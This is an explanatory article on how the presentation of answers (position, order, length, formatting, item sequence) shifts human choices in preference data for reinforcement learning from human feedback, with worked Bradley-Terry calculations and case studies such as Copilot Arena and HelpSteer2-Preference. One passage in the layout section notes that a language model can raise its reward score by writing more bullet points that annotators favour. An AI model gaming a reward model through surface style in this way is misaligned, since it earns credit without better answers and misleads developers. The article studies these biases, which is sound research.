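# How the presentation of candidate responses shifts human choices in preference comparisons

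## How comparisons between answers are collected and used in training

In a preference comparison, a person sees two or more answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Companies that build language models collect these choices in large numbers and train new models on them. The person choosing, called the annotator, may be a paid worker with written instructions or someone who opened a chatbot for help with an email. The choice depends partly on what the answers say and partly on their presentation, which includes their order, length, use of headings and bullet points, how fast they appear, and any note shown with them. Presentation can produce a tilt, a systematic shift of recorded choices toward one kind of answer for reasons unrelated to what the answer claims or does.

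The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they sample new answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward higher scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify, so the way answers are presented could easily influence people's choices at that stage.

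### From a prompt to a stored label

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The developer generates two answers, usually with the model being trained or a closely related one. An annotator sees answer A on the left and answer B on the right, reads both, and clicks the one they prefer.

Many interfaces let annotators rate their preference on a scale instead of only picking the better answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, gives the example of a five-point scale running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow a tie. Before fitting the reward model, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. If both answers are wrong, the less bad one is still labeled "chosen".

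HelpSteer3, a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, holds 40,476 such records. Each contains the conversation so far, two responses, an overall preference score, and the separate scores and short reasons of up to three annotators. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* converts each record into a prompt, a chosen text and a rejected text for training. A negative score makes the first response the chosen one, and a positive score makes it the second. If the score is zero, the code uses the first response as both the chosen and the rejected text, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. The output does not record which side of the screen each answer appeared on or how long it took to load.

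Developers collect comparisons through three main kinds of interface. In paid annotation, a developer agrees on instructions with a data vendor and receives labels in weekly batches. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract, spread over about six weeks, costs roughly $500,000. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, workers talked with the model, chose between two possible replies, and could add notes.

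Public arenas are websites where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the best known, which had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Voters could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they had decided. The site, now called Arena, is mainly known for its rankings of models. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The company also shares some user feedback with model developers, according to Arena's *How It Works*.

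The remaining source is the product itself. According to Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its tool for building with Google's models, users may occasionally see two responses to their prompt and be asked to pick one. Google stores the prompt, the responses, the vote, and details such as the model and its settings. The policy doesn't list screen position, although that could fall under the "system metadata" that Google also keeps. Some users don't answer these requests, so the votes come only from those who are willing to. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a ChatGPT user complained about the two-answer screen and its warning that responses "may take a moment to load", and reported deleting the chat whenever the screen appears.

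### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

A pile of wins and losses is not yet a set of scores. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances.

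The formula is simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of an outcome with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds that A beats B are exactly r_A − r_B. This makes log-odds a convenient unit for presentation effects, since a push of a given size adds the same amount to every contest, whoever was ahead. Going from 50% to 55% is a shift of about 0.2. The same shift moves a lopsided contest less:

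| Chance of winning | Log-odds | Chance after adding 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 55.0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 64.7% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 78.6% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 91.7% |

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer taken together. To fit it, developers minimize a loss, a measure of how badly the scores predicted the annotator's choice. For a single comparison, Lambert gives it as

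loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected) = ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If the reward model scores carpet answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.8, the gap of 0.4 means it predicts that A wins 60% of the time. If the annotator clicks A, the loss is 0.51, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator clicks B, the loss is 0.91, and training narrows it by a larger amount. If sixty of a hundred annotators choose A, the total loss is lowest when the gap is 0.41, the log-odds of 60%. Chiang and colleagues fit their arena rankings with the same loss, but they score whole models instead of single answers.

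This procedure does not account for why the annotator chose an answer. Choosing A for its sound advice widens the gap between the scores of A and B by the same amount as choosing it for its neat numbered list.

### Layout and surface style

Presentation includes surface style and layout, which affect training differently. Surface style is part of the answer's text and covers length, headings, bold, lists, emoji and tone. Layout is set by the interface and does not appear in the text. It covers position, order, timing and attached notes. A reward model normally receives only the prompt and the answer, so it can learn directly that annotators like bullet points, and the language model can then earn higher scores by writing more of them. The reward model cannot learn that annotators prefer answers on the left, because its input does not include their position.

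Layout can still affect the reward model if it correlates with features of the text. Suppose two models write equally good answers and whichever answer comes first wins 55% of the time. If the screen always puts the newer model's answer first, that model wins 55% of the votes, and the loss is lowest when its answers score 0.2 higher. The reward model can produce this difference only by using features of the text that distinguish the two models' answers, and such features are easy to find. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 18 language models and found that the models differ sharply in their use of headers and in how they open and close an answer. One model's openings hardly varied for a given prompt, while the openings of two different models differed almost as much as those of two answers drawn at random from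 the whole collection.

If the order is random, each model gets the favoured place half the time and the 0.2 disappears, but a strong position effect still weakens the training signal. Suppose an answer would win 73% of the time without a position effect, which corresponds to a gap of 1, and position adds or subtracts 1.5. The better answer now wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, or 65% overall. A reward model given only the text would learn a gap of 0.62. It would still rank the answers correctly, but the gap would be more than a third too small.

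Some features can be either layout or part of the text. A rationale, an argument shown to the annotator alongside an answer, is layout when the interface displays it in a separate box and the training data leave it out. It is part of the text if the model writes it into its answer.

### Measuring a presentation effect

In *Preference Data*, Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" and notes that the effects of subtle changes are not well studied. The existing studies use four designs, and they support different conclusions.

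The cheapest way to detect a position effect is to randomize which answer goes on the left. The left-hand answers are then no better on average than the right-hand ones, so a lasting surplus of left-hand votes must come from position. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, randomized the sides in a study of advertisements inside chatbot answers. Excluding ties, their annotators chose the left-hand version 50.8% of the time when the ads carried a "Sponsored" label and 50.9% when they did not. Each condition had 1,548 comparisons, which gives a sampling error of about 1.3 points if the choices are independent. The result is therefore consistent with no position effect, but also with a lean of about three points. An average like this could conceal some people who lean left and others who lean right, but there is little sign of that here. The annotators' individual rates spread by five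 to six points, no more than chance would produce over the roughly 49 comparisons that each typically judged. Random placement also cannot show which votes would have changed if the sides had been swapped.

Showing the same pair again in flipped order helps show whether position affected an individual vote, but people sometimes change their answers even when position isn't the cause. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the paper tested models only on pairs where the annotator had called one response "much better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers less direct evidence of inconsistency, since it compares ratings on similar rather than identical prompts.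 In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts.

A position effect shows up as an imbalance among the answers that change when the order is flipped. Noise alone should make people pick the first slot twice about as often as the second slot twice, whereas a position effect makes one of these more common. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) illustrates the difference with an automated judge. In one study, flipping the order changed the judge's verdict in 8.8% of cases, and the judge leaned toward the second item by 0.036 on a probability scale. In another, the verdict changed in 8.5% of cases, but the judge leaned toward the first item by only 0.003. Ai and colleagues also tested only language models as judges. The models' verdicts were inconsistent after the flip 31% of the time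 on average, a figure that does not carry over to people. Human annotators who see the pair again too soon may remember and repeat their earlier choice, while a longer wait adds noise.

Often the votes already exist and nobody can stage them again. An analyst can then add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds(first beats second) = r_first − r_second + γ

*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) traces this form to sport, where γ is the advantage of playing at home. A γ of 0.2 means that the first answer wins 55% of comparisons between equally strong answers. Arenas can add terms for differences in length or formatting, which they call style control. The estimate of γ is trustworthy if placement was random, but estimates for style are less reliable because length is not randomly assigned. Long answers may contain more information,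 and the regression cannot separate the effect of information from that of length unless it also includes a good measure of information. Using a single γ also assumes that position matters equally for every pair of answers. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, built a model for chess in which the order effect can be larger between stronger players. Position could likewise matter more for some pairs of answers than for others, and a single γ would average over those differences.

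Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed gives the best evidence about causes. Ai and colleagues took 258 conversations, put the same advertisement at four different places in the same answer, and had annotators compare the versions in pairs, with and without the "Sponsored" label. Their fitted scores imply that, excluding ties, an ad late in the answer beat an ad after the answer about 56% of the time when neither was labeled and about 41% of the time when both were. Labeling the ads therefore reversed the preference, shifting the log-odds by about 0.6.

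Even here the control is imperfect, because a language model reworded each ad slightly to fit its surroundings. The label also gives readers true and relevant information, so those who react to it are responding to more than appearance. Changing only bold type or list markers avoids the problem with the label. But such a test still measures the effect only for the prompts and annotators it used, and the effect's influence on training depends on how often the answers developers collect differ in that feature.

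## Copilot Arena: when the top suggestion wins 82% of the time

In Copilot Arena, a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, programmers picked the top suggestion 82% of the time. Position hardly mattered when people compared advertisements in chatbot answers, where they picked the left-hand version about 51% of the time. An ordinary coding assistant waits for a pause in typing and then proposes the next piece of code in faint "ghost text". Copilot Arena proposes two versions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top one, Shift+Tab inserts the bottom one, and continuing to type dismisses both. The extension counts each acceptance as a vote for the model that wrote the code.

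To keep the comparison fair, the extension described in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the two suggestions in random order, holds back the faster one until both are ready, and shows only one if they are identical. Over three months it served more than 4.5 million suggestions to 1,642 users and collected 11,604 votes. Users took a median of 7 seconds to vote after the suggestions appeared. They voted by accepting code while writing their own programs, and were not paid to compare suggestions.

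The 82% figure comes from an earlier post, LMArena's *Copilot Arena's Initial Leaderboard, Insights, and a New Prompting Method*, which covers just over 10,000 votes cast between October 16 and November 11, 2024. Chi and colleagues later put the share at 86%. Even if all of the roughly 1,600 additional votes had gone to the top suggestion, the share would have reached only about 84.5%, so the two figures must come from somewhat different sets of votes, though the effect is very large in both.

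### Two readings of the 82%

One reading is that everyone compares the suggestions, and being on top adds a constant ln(0.82 / 0.18), or about 1.5, to a suggestion's log-odds of being chosen. If two suggestions are equally good, the top one then wins 82% of the time, but the bottom one can win more often if it is enough better.

The other reading is that some votes involve no comparison at all. Suppose a share q of votes go straight to the top suggestion and the rest split evenly. Then

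q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.82

which gives q = 0.64. On this reading, 64% of the votes say nothing about which suggestion was better. They might come from particular people who never compare, or from anyone in a hurry. The later figure of 86% would raise the push to 1.8 and the share of votes without comparison to 72%.

The two readings differ most when the bottom suggestion is much better. Suppose a suggestion would win 90% of votes if position had no effect. With a constant push of 1.5 log-odds toward the top, it still wins about 66% of the time from the bottom. If 64% of votes go to the top suggestion regardless of quality, it wins only 32%, and even a perfect suggestion could win at most 36%. Occasionally putting a plainly broken suggestion on top would therefore quickly show which reading fits better.

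Copilot Arena reports how often users accepted suggestions from two of the models in each position. The last two rows of the table show the difference between those rates.

| Model | Accepted when on top | Accepted when at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% |
| Difference in percentage points | 1.7 | 10.6 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.14 | 0.73 |

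Sonnet's lead nearly vanishes in the top position and is large in the bottom one, and neither reading fits this pattern well. If position gave a constant push, Sonnet's lead in log-odds would be the same in both positions. If a fixed share of votes involved no comparison, its lead in percentage points would be the same, because the same share of votes would involve a comparison in both cases.

In the table, the top suggestion won 87% of the time when Flash was underneath and 77% of the time when Sonnet was. Which of the two models was on top made little difference. This would make sense if many users treat the top suggestion as the default and switch only when the bottom one is clearly better.

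This inference rests on only four percentages. The team chose these two models as an illustration, and the models may have faced different opponents. Each model had at least 1,000 votes. If the votes were independent, chance alone would produce a mismatch this large less than 2% of the time, but votes from the same person are not independent.

Comparing how often each user chose the top suggestion would help more. If position influences everyone equally, these rates should cluster around 82%. If some users never compare the suggestions and the rest are unaffected by position, there should be one group near 100% and another near 50%. Chi and colleagues logged a user ID and each model's position with every vote, so their data could distinguish these cases, although the paper reports only the overall share. The analysis would need users who voted many times, because the average user cast about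 seven votes. Someone with an 82% chance of choosing the top suggestion on each vote would have about a 25% chance of choosing it all seven times.

The team took the median voting time of seven seconds as a sign that people were reading the suggestions and not just pressing Tab by instinct. That seems right for most votes, but seven seconds is also enough to read the top suggestion and accept it without looking at the other. *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022), a study of 20 programmers using GitHub Copilot, describes one participant who rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds.

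Chi and colleagues found that users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the first suggestion and 9 seconds to choose the second. Users who chose the second suggestion took longer when the two pieces of code were more similar, as one would expect if they were looking for differences, but users who chose the first did not. This difference is the best evidence that many votes for the first suggestion involved little comparison, though it is a correlation and the pairs may have differed in other ways.

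### Keys, reading order and the belief in a ranking

The most obvious cause is the keyboard. Programmers already use Tab to accept suggestions from other assistants, while Shift+Tab takes two keys and has to be learned. The 6-second median is evidence against a pure reflex, but effort could still be a cause, because someone can read both suggestions, find them equally good, and take the one that is easier to accept.

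Experiments with shelves of goods show that small differences in effort can strongly affect choices between equivalent options. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, describes a 2009 experiment in a mock shop where each shelf held four identical items in a row. The experimenters put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, supposedly to monitor them, which led them to reach with the other hand without being told to. Right-hand users took 62% of their items from the far right and 8% from the far left. Left-hand users took 7% from the far right and 63% from the far left. Since the items on a shelf were the same, the hand people used must have caused the reversal. Code suggestions usually differ, so effort would probably matter most when they are about equally good.

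Reading order could produce the same bias even if the keys had no effect. A programmer reads the top suggestion first and has little reason to read the other if the first is good enough. Barke and colleagues describe what they call acceleration, in which programmers already know what they want to write and use the assistant to type it faster. These programmers accept a suggestion after checking it for a few expected keywords or structures. Copilot Arena users took 3 seconds longer to choose the bottom suggestion, which is consistent with reading downward and stopping early. However, if users stop at the first acceptable suggestion, the quality of the top one should matter a lot, and the figures for Sonnet and Flash suggest otherwise.

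Some users may also think the better suggestion comes first, as they would with search results. GitHub Copilot can list several suggestions in a separate pane, and Barke and colleagues noticed that some participants assumed the list was ranked. One thought the top suggestion must be closest to what they wanted, and another studied the first closely and skimmed the rest. These observations come from a few people using a different product, so they show that some people hold this belief, but not how common it is. The user instructions printed in Chi and colleagues' paper do not mention that the order is random.

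Swapping the two keys for half the users would isolate the effect of the keyboard, and telling half of them that the order is random would test whether they favor the top suggestion because they think it is ranked higher. The team has not reported either experiment. The closest available comparison is its later tool for editing code, in which the programmer highlights some code, types an instruction, and sees two proposed edits in left and right panels, again in random order. People who have just written a request may also be more willing to read both replies. Arena collected more than 3,000 votes this way but gives no figures for how often each side won, so we can't tell whether the position bias was smaller.

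### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known demonstration of a large position effect is much older. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling more than we can know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people. Among people who chose an end pair, about 78% chose the rightmost, or roughly 1.25 in log-odds. That is close to the size of the effect in Copilot Arena, but it favours the last item people would come to rather than the first.

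Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people held off on choosing the items they saw first in case something better came later. A passerby asked to judge four pairs has a reason to look at all of them, while a programmer in the middle of a line has much less reason to look at a second suggestion. That difference may explain why the two effects run in opposite directions, although nobody has tested this by comparing the two tasks directly.

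None of the passersby mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the interviewers suggested it. Asking annotators to explain their choices is therefore unlikely to reveal even a strong position effect.

The stockings result is also less general than sometimes assumed. In a series of experiments, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found that people preferred the rightmost item only in one specific spatial arrangement. In Japanese supermarkets, Nakajima and colleagues counted 738 items taken from the right row and 620 from the left where a product filled two rows. The right row's 54% share shows a much weaker preference than in the stockings study. An earlier study of Californian supermarkets found that shoppers preferred the middle.

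*Position effects in choice from simultaneous displays*, a review, reports that the favoured position varies with the setting. Dishes are chosen more often at the beginning or end of a menu, and multiple-choice answers in the middle. Researchers still disagree about why. One proposal is that people take what is easiest to reach, but *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* argues that people believe the best items are in the centre. When participants chose among three attractive faces or paintings, 44 took the middle one, against 26 and 27 for the two sides. The preference disappeared when the three were unattractive, which ease of reach would not predict. There is a similar disagreement over Copilot Arena, where an easier key and a belief about ranking could both favour the top suggestion. The 82% should not be applied to other interfaces. In side-by-side chat comparisons, for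 example, the measured position effects are small.

### What random order repairs

Random order keeps Copilot Arena's ranking fair, since no model gains from position on average. If a system chose which suggestion went on top, its choice would get the whole advantage.

The votes are still less informative than careful comparisons would be, and the loss is greater if many people don't compare the suggestions at all. Suppose a model would win 60% of careful comparisons against some rival. If position shifts the log-odds of every vote by 1.5, the model wins 87% of the time on top and 25% at the bottom, or 56% overall. If people instead take the top suggestion without comparing in 64% of votes, and compare carefully in the rest, it wins 53.6% overall. It would then take nearly eight times as many votes as with careful comparison to be equally confident that the model is better.

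Chi and colleagues fitted their ranking with a Bradley-Terry model that has no term for position. If position gives the top suggestion a constant advantage, adding a position term would recover the full difference between models. If many votes are instead cast without comparing the suggestions, the term would recover only about 60% of the difference, because the records don't show which votes those were.

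Another option is to discard the suspect votes. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, used Copilot Arena data to test how well language models predict developers' choices. They kept only votes for the second suggestion, because people who accept the first may not have properly looked at the second. On a sample of 30 of these pairs, a majority of human annotators agreed with the original user 83% of the time. Votes for the second suggestion therefore carry information about which code people prefer. The paper gives no matching figure for votes for the first suggestion, so the check cannot show how much less reliable those are.

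At the 86% rate, the filter would leave only about 1,600 of the 11,604 votes. If users switch to the bottom suggestion only when it is clearly better, the remaining pairs are also unusually easy to judge, and agreement on them will be higher than on typical pairs. And because the preferred code is now always the second item, a judge that answered "second" every time would get a perfect score. Mittal and colleagues guarded against this by showing the language models each pair in both orders.

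## HelpSteer2-Preference and the position effect in side-by-side chat answers

In HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset of paid comparisons between chat answers, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The gap is about 0.13 in log-odds, less than a tenth of the bias toward the top suggestion in Copilot Arena. It may have little to do with position, because each pair appears in only one order and the second answers may have been better.

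*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA collected the data through the vendor Scale AI. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. They rated both responses on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), and gave their reasons. Annotators could reject both responses as too bad to compare, but they could not declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look closely at small differences.

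To get one verdict per task, the team averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result. It dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three scores were more than two points apart. Rounding brought back ties, because a task ended at zero if, for example, two annotators slightly preferred Response 1 and one slightly preferred Response 2. In all, 22% of tasks ended at zero. Among the roughly 7,100 tasks with a winner, Response 2 won 53.3%, more than chance would explain. Most of Response 2's lead comes from the weakest verdicts.

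| Verdict | Response 1 preferred | Response 2 preferred | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% | 0.22 |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% | 0.06 |
| All verdicts with a winner | 36.5% | 41.6% | 0.13 |

### Better answers or a later impression

Wang and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour what they read last (a recency effect).

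Stronger models could explain the whole gap only if they appeared as Response 2 considerably more often than as Response 1. If the stronger model in each pair would win 60% of the time, it would have to be Response 2 in about two-thirds of pairs. If it would win 70% of the time, it would have to be Response 2 in 58% of pairs. Random ordering would almost never produce such an imbalance over thousands of pairs, so the way NVIDIA built the pairs would have to favour one slot. Records of which model wrote each response would show whether this happened.

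The votes alone cannot settle the question. Let q be the average quality advantage of the second responses and s the push toward whatever comes second, both in log-odds. The data reveal only their approximate sum:

q + s = 0.13

The second responses' lead of 0.13 could come entirely from better quality (q) or entirely from a position effect (s). The position effect could even be 0.30 if the second responses were worse by 0.17. Showing the same pairs in flipped order would reverse the sign of q and leave s unchanged. If the second slot then led by 0.05, for example, s would be 0.09 and q would be 0.04.

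The separate helpfulness ratings don't show whether annotators preferred Response 2 more often because it was better or because they saw it second. They rated Response 2 higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 higher in 33.9%, nearly the same gap as in their preferences. Better answers could explain the higher ratings, but so could a recency effect, because annotators rated the two responses as part of the same task.

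The gap is larger in slight verdicts than in strong ones, by 0.16 in log-odds with a sampling error of about 0.05. This is weak evidence for a position effect, because order should matter most when annotators can hardly tell the answers apart. If stronger models caused the gap, it should be at least as clear in the strong verdicts, since a stronger model also wins more of the lopsided comparisons. But two models might fail badly equally often and differ mainly in polish, in which case the better one would also get its extra wins in slight verdicts.

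Both causes could contribute, in which case the position effect would give stronger models a little undeserved credit in training. If the stronger model came second in two-thirds of pairs, a position effect of 0.13 would raise its score by about 0.04 on average, increasing a 60% chance of winning to 61%.

Wang and colleagues swapped the responses in one experiment, but only in the training data. To train a reward model that reads both responses together, they added copies of the examples with the responses exchanged and the labels changed to match. This helps stop the model from learning that second answers tend to win, but it cannot correct a vote that would have gone the other way if the annotator had seen the responses in the opposite order.

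### What flipped pairs can show

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) did show people some pairs in both orders. The study compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, using workers from Karya, a data company. The workers read the answers on a smartphone, spent about five minutes on each task, and explained their choices aloud. Three workers judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The team repeated 10% of the pairs, nearly 2,000, with A and B swapped. On average, more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, and the team concluded that position bias was very low.

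This result limits the average position effect. When each pair is judged in both orders, a slot can gain an advantage only from pairs whose verdict changes when the order is flipped. If 10% of pairs change, the gap between the slots can be at most ten percentage points, such as 55% to 45%. The result is therefore still consistent with a gap as large as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference.

The reported consistency of "over 90%" also leaves room for a strong position effect on close pairs. Suppose 85% of pairs have a response that wins in either order, and the other 15% are so close that only position matters. If the favoured slot has a 73% chance of winning each close pair, about 61% of the close verdicts will change when the order is flipped. That is 9% of all verdicts, so consistency is 91%. With no position effect, the close pairs would be coin tosses, so half of their verdicts would change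 and consistency would be 92.5%. Both results fit "over 90%". In the case with a position effect, the favoured slot would win 53.5% of all verdicts, almost exactly Response 2's share in HelpSteer2-Preference.

Other features of the study raised its consistency. A pair that workers called a tie both times counted as consistent, although position might have mattered if they had been forced to choose. Majority voting smoothed out individual changes of mind. Some winners were probably easy to pick, since workers noticed many grammatical errors in languages such as Odia and Tamil. By comparison, the repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed only 68% of the time. Consistency therefore depends heavily on how hard the pairs are and how many people vote on each.

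Watts and colleagues have more direct evidence against a large average effect. They put each model in slots A and B equally often, and the workers showed no particular preference for either slot. The team could test this more sharply by counting how many of the changed verdicts went to A both times and how many went to B both times, especially if it counted close pairs separately.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured position bias in people in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They had 75 crowd workers judge 750 pairs of answers to 25 questions, following a test they had designed for language models. The evaluator sees each pair in both orders, and a choice counts as biased if the same slot wins both times. By this measure, 20% of people's choices were biased. Someone choosing at random would pick the same slot twice about 50% of the time (25% for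 each slot), so people appear to do better than chance. But random choice is a low standard, since a reader with firm opinions about the answers would score close to zero.

The 20% is the share for whichever slot won both times more often. If the other slot also won both times in 20% of cases, choices would often be inconsistent, but there would be no average position effect. If the other slot never won both times, the favoured slot would win 60% of choices overall, a shift of 0.41 in log-odds. The human result is compatible with both cases. For GPT-4, Koo and colleagues report both shares, 17% for the first slot and 6% for the last, which shows a clear lean toward the first.

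### Compar:IA's even split

Compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government, has the most even split of all. Its voters are unpaid and need no account (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 of its votes with a winner, mainly to measure the influence of length and formatting. Model A won 49.94% of them. The sampling error is 0.13 points, so if A always means the left-hand answer, the average position effect is less than a tenth of the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference.

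But A may not mean the left-hand answer. Zilinskas and colleagues call the split consistent with the "balanced construction" of the dataset but do not explain how the balancing worked. If the site put models on random sides before people voted, and the dataset kept those sides, the split is strong evidence against an average position effect. If someone shuffled the A and B labels afterward, the split would be close to 50% even if every voter had chosen the answer on the left.

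*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined human votes from three datasets and randomly labeled one response in each pair A and the other B. People preferred B almost exactly half the time because the labels were random.

The rest of the Compar:IA data doesn't resolve the question. In a mode that sets a large model against a small one, model A won 49.6% of votes. The share would probably be further from 50% if the large model were always A, so either the sides or the labels must have been mixed, and both would produce the same even split. Unless the dataset preserves the positions that voters saw, the 49.94% should not count as evidence about position.

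The randomized study of advertisements in chatbot answers, in which people chose left and right almost equally often, is more informative. If Response 2 in HelpSteer2-Preference was on the right, its 53.3% share is about three standard errors above the right-hand share in that study. But the advertising study used a different task, in which people compared versions of the same answer and could declare a tie.

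In a newer dataset, from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 15 annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Leaving out ties, they preferred the first answer in 58% to 64% of judgments on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality, or 0.3 to 0.6 in log-odds. Haste is an unlikely cause, because the annotators took an average of 12 minutes per pair and wrote a reason for each judgment. As with HelpSteer2-Preference, the lean could come from position or from better models appearing more often in one slot. But a recency effect common to all such comparisons would not explain both results, because the two datasets lean in opposite directions.

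### The sequence of items

Annotators usually judge many items in a row, and the previous item can affect their judgment of the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this effect in several existing datasets. In one, crowd workers scored batches of 100 machine translations on a 100-point slider. At least 15 workers scored each batch, all in the same order. The researchers predicted each score from the translation's average score across workers and the worker's previous score. If people judged only the translation in front of them, the previous score would not improve the prediction.

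Among reliable workers, each extra point given to one translation was associated with 0.03 extra points for the next, compared with 0.19 among workers who had failed the quality checks. The carry-over among reliable workers fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still getting used to the scale at the start.

Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than translations that followed a poor one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because everyone had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues note that someone could raise or lower a system's score by always showing its output after good or bad translations.

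When workers chose between two answers, the effect was the opposite. In one task they judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other they judged which of two events happened first. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, giving one answer lowered the log-odds of giving it again by 0.17 in the sentence task and 0.57 in the event task. On an evenly balanced question, they would repeat their last answer about 48% of the time in the sentence task and 43% in the event task. One explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical answers is due to end. Workers who rated the emotions in news headlines showed no clear effect if their ratings agreed reasonably well with those of experts.

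Preference comparisons also involve choosing between two options, so annotators might become reluctant to pick the same side several times in a row, but none of these experiments used chat answers. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order so that order effects average out across workers, though individual judgments can still shift. The annotators for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) each saw the texts in a different random order. One noticed a tendency to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones. The different orders may explain some of the disagreement between annotators.

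The order of questions about a single item can also affect the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators labeled tweets for both hate speech and offensive language. They marked 46.6% as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators always rated the responses before comparing them, and their preferences might have been different if the comparison had come first.

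### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and position effects vary widely between models. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve models, which on average gave the same verdict 64.8% of the time after the two answers were swapped. The three most consistent, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, did so 83% to 87% of the time. Across all twelve, the models chose the first answer in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%. Wedgwood and colleagues found that three other models favored the second answer, with GPT-5.1 choosing it 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. Their random labeling does make this a valid test for the models, because the models saw the answers after the shuffle. Developers can cancel the average effect by asking a model about each pair in both orders, but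 doing the same with people would double the cost.

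## Length, formatting and waiting time in public model arenas

In side-by-side chat comparisons, an answer's length affects people's choices far more than its side of the screen. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated both effects from 115,396 comparisons on Arena. Appearing on the right added 0.02 to an answer's log-odds of winning, enough to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%. Being one standard deviation longer than the rival answer, or roughly three times as long in these data, added 0.39, enough to raise that chance from 50% to 60%.

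Most such estimates come from public arenas, which collect very many votes on answers that vary in length and style. These lengths aren't randomly assigned, so analysts have to work out how much of a long answer's success is due to length itself.

### How style control works

Style control is the usual method for estimating how much of a model's rank comes from writing long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced it in an August 2024 post, *Does style matter?*

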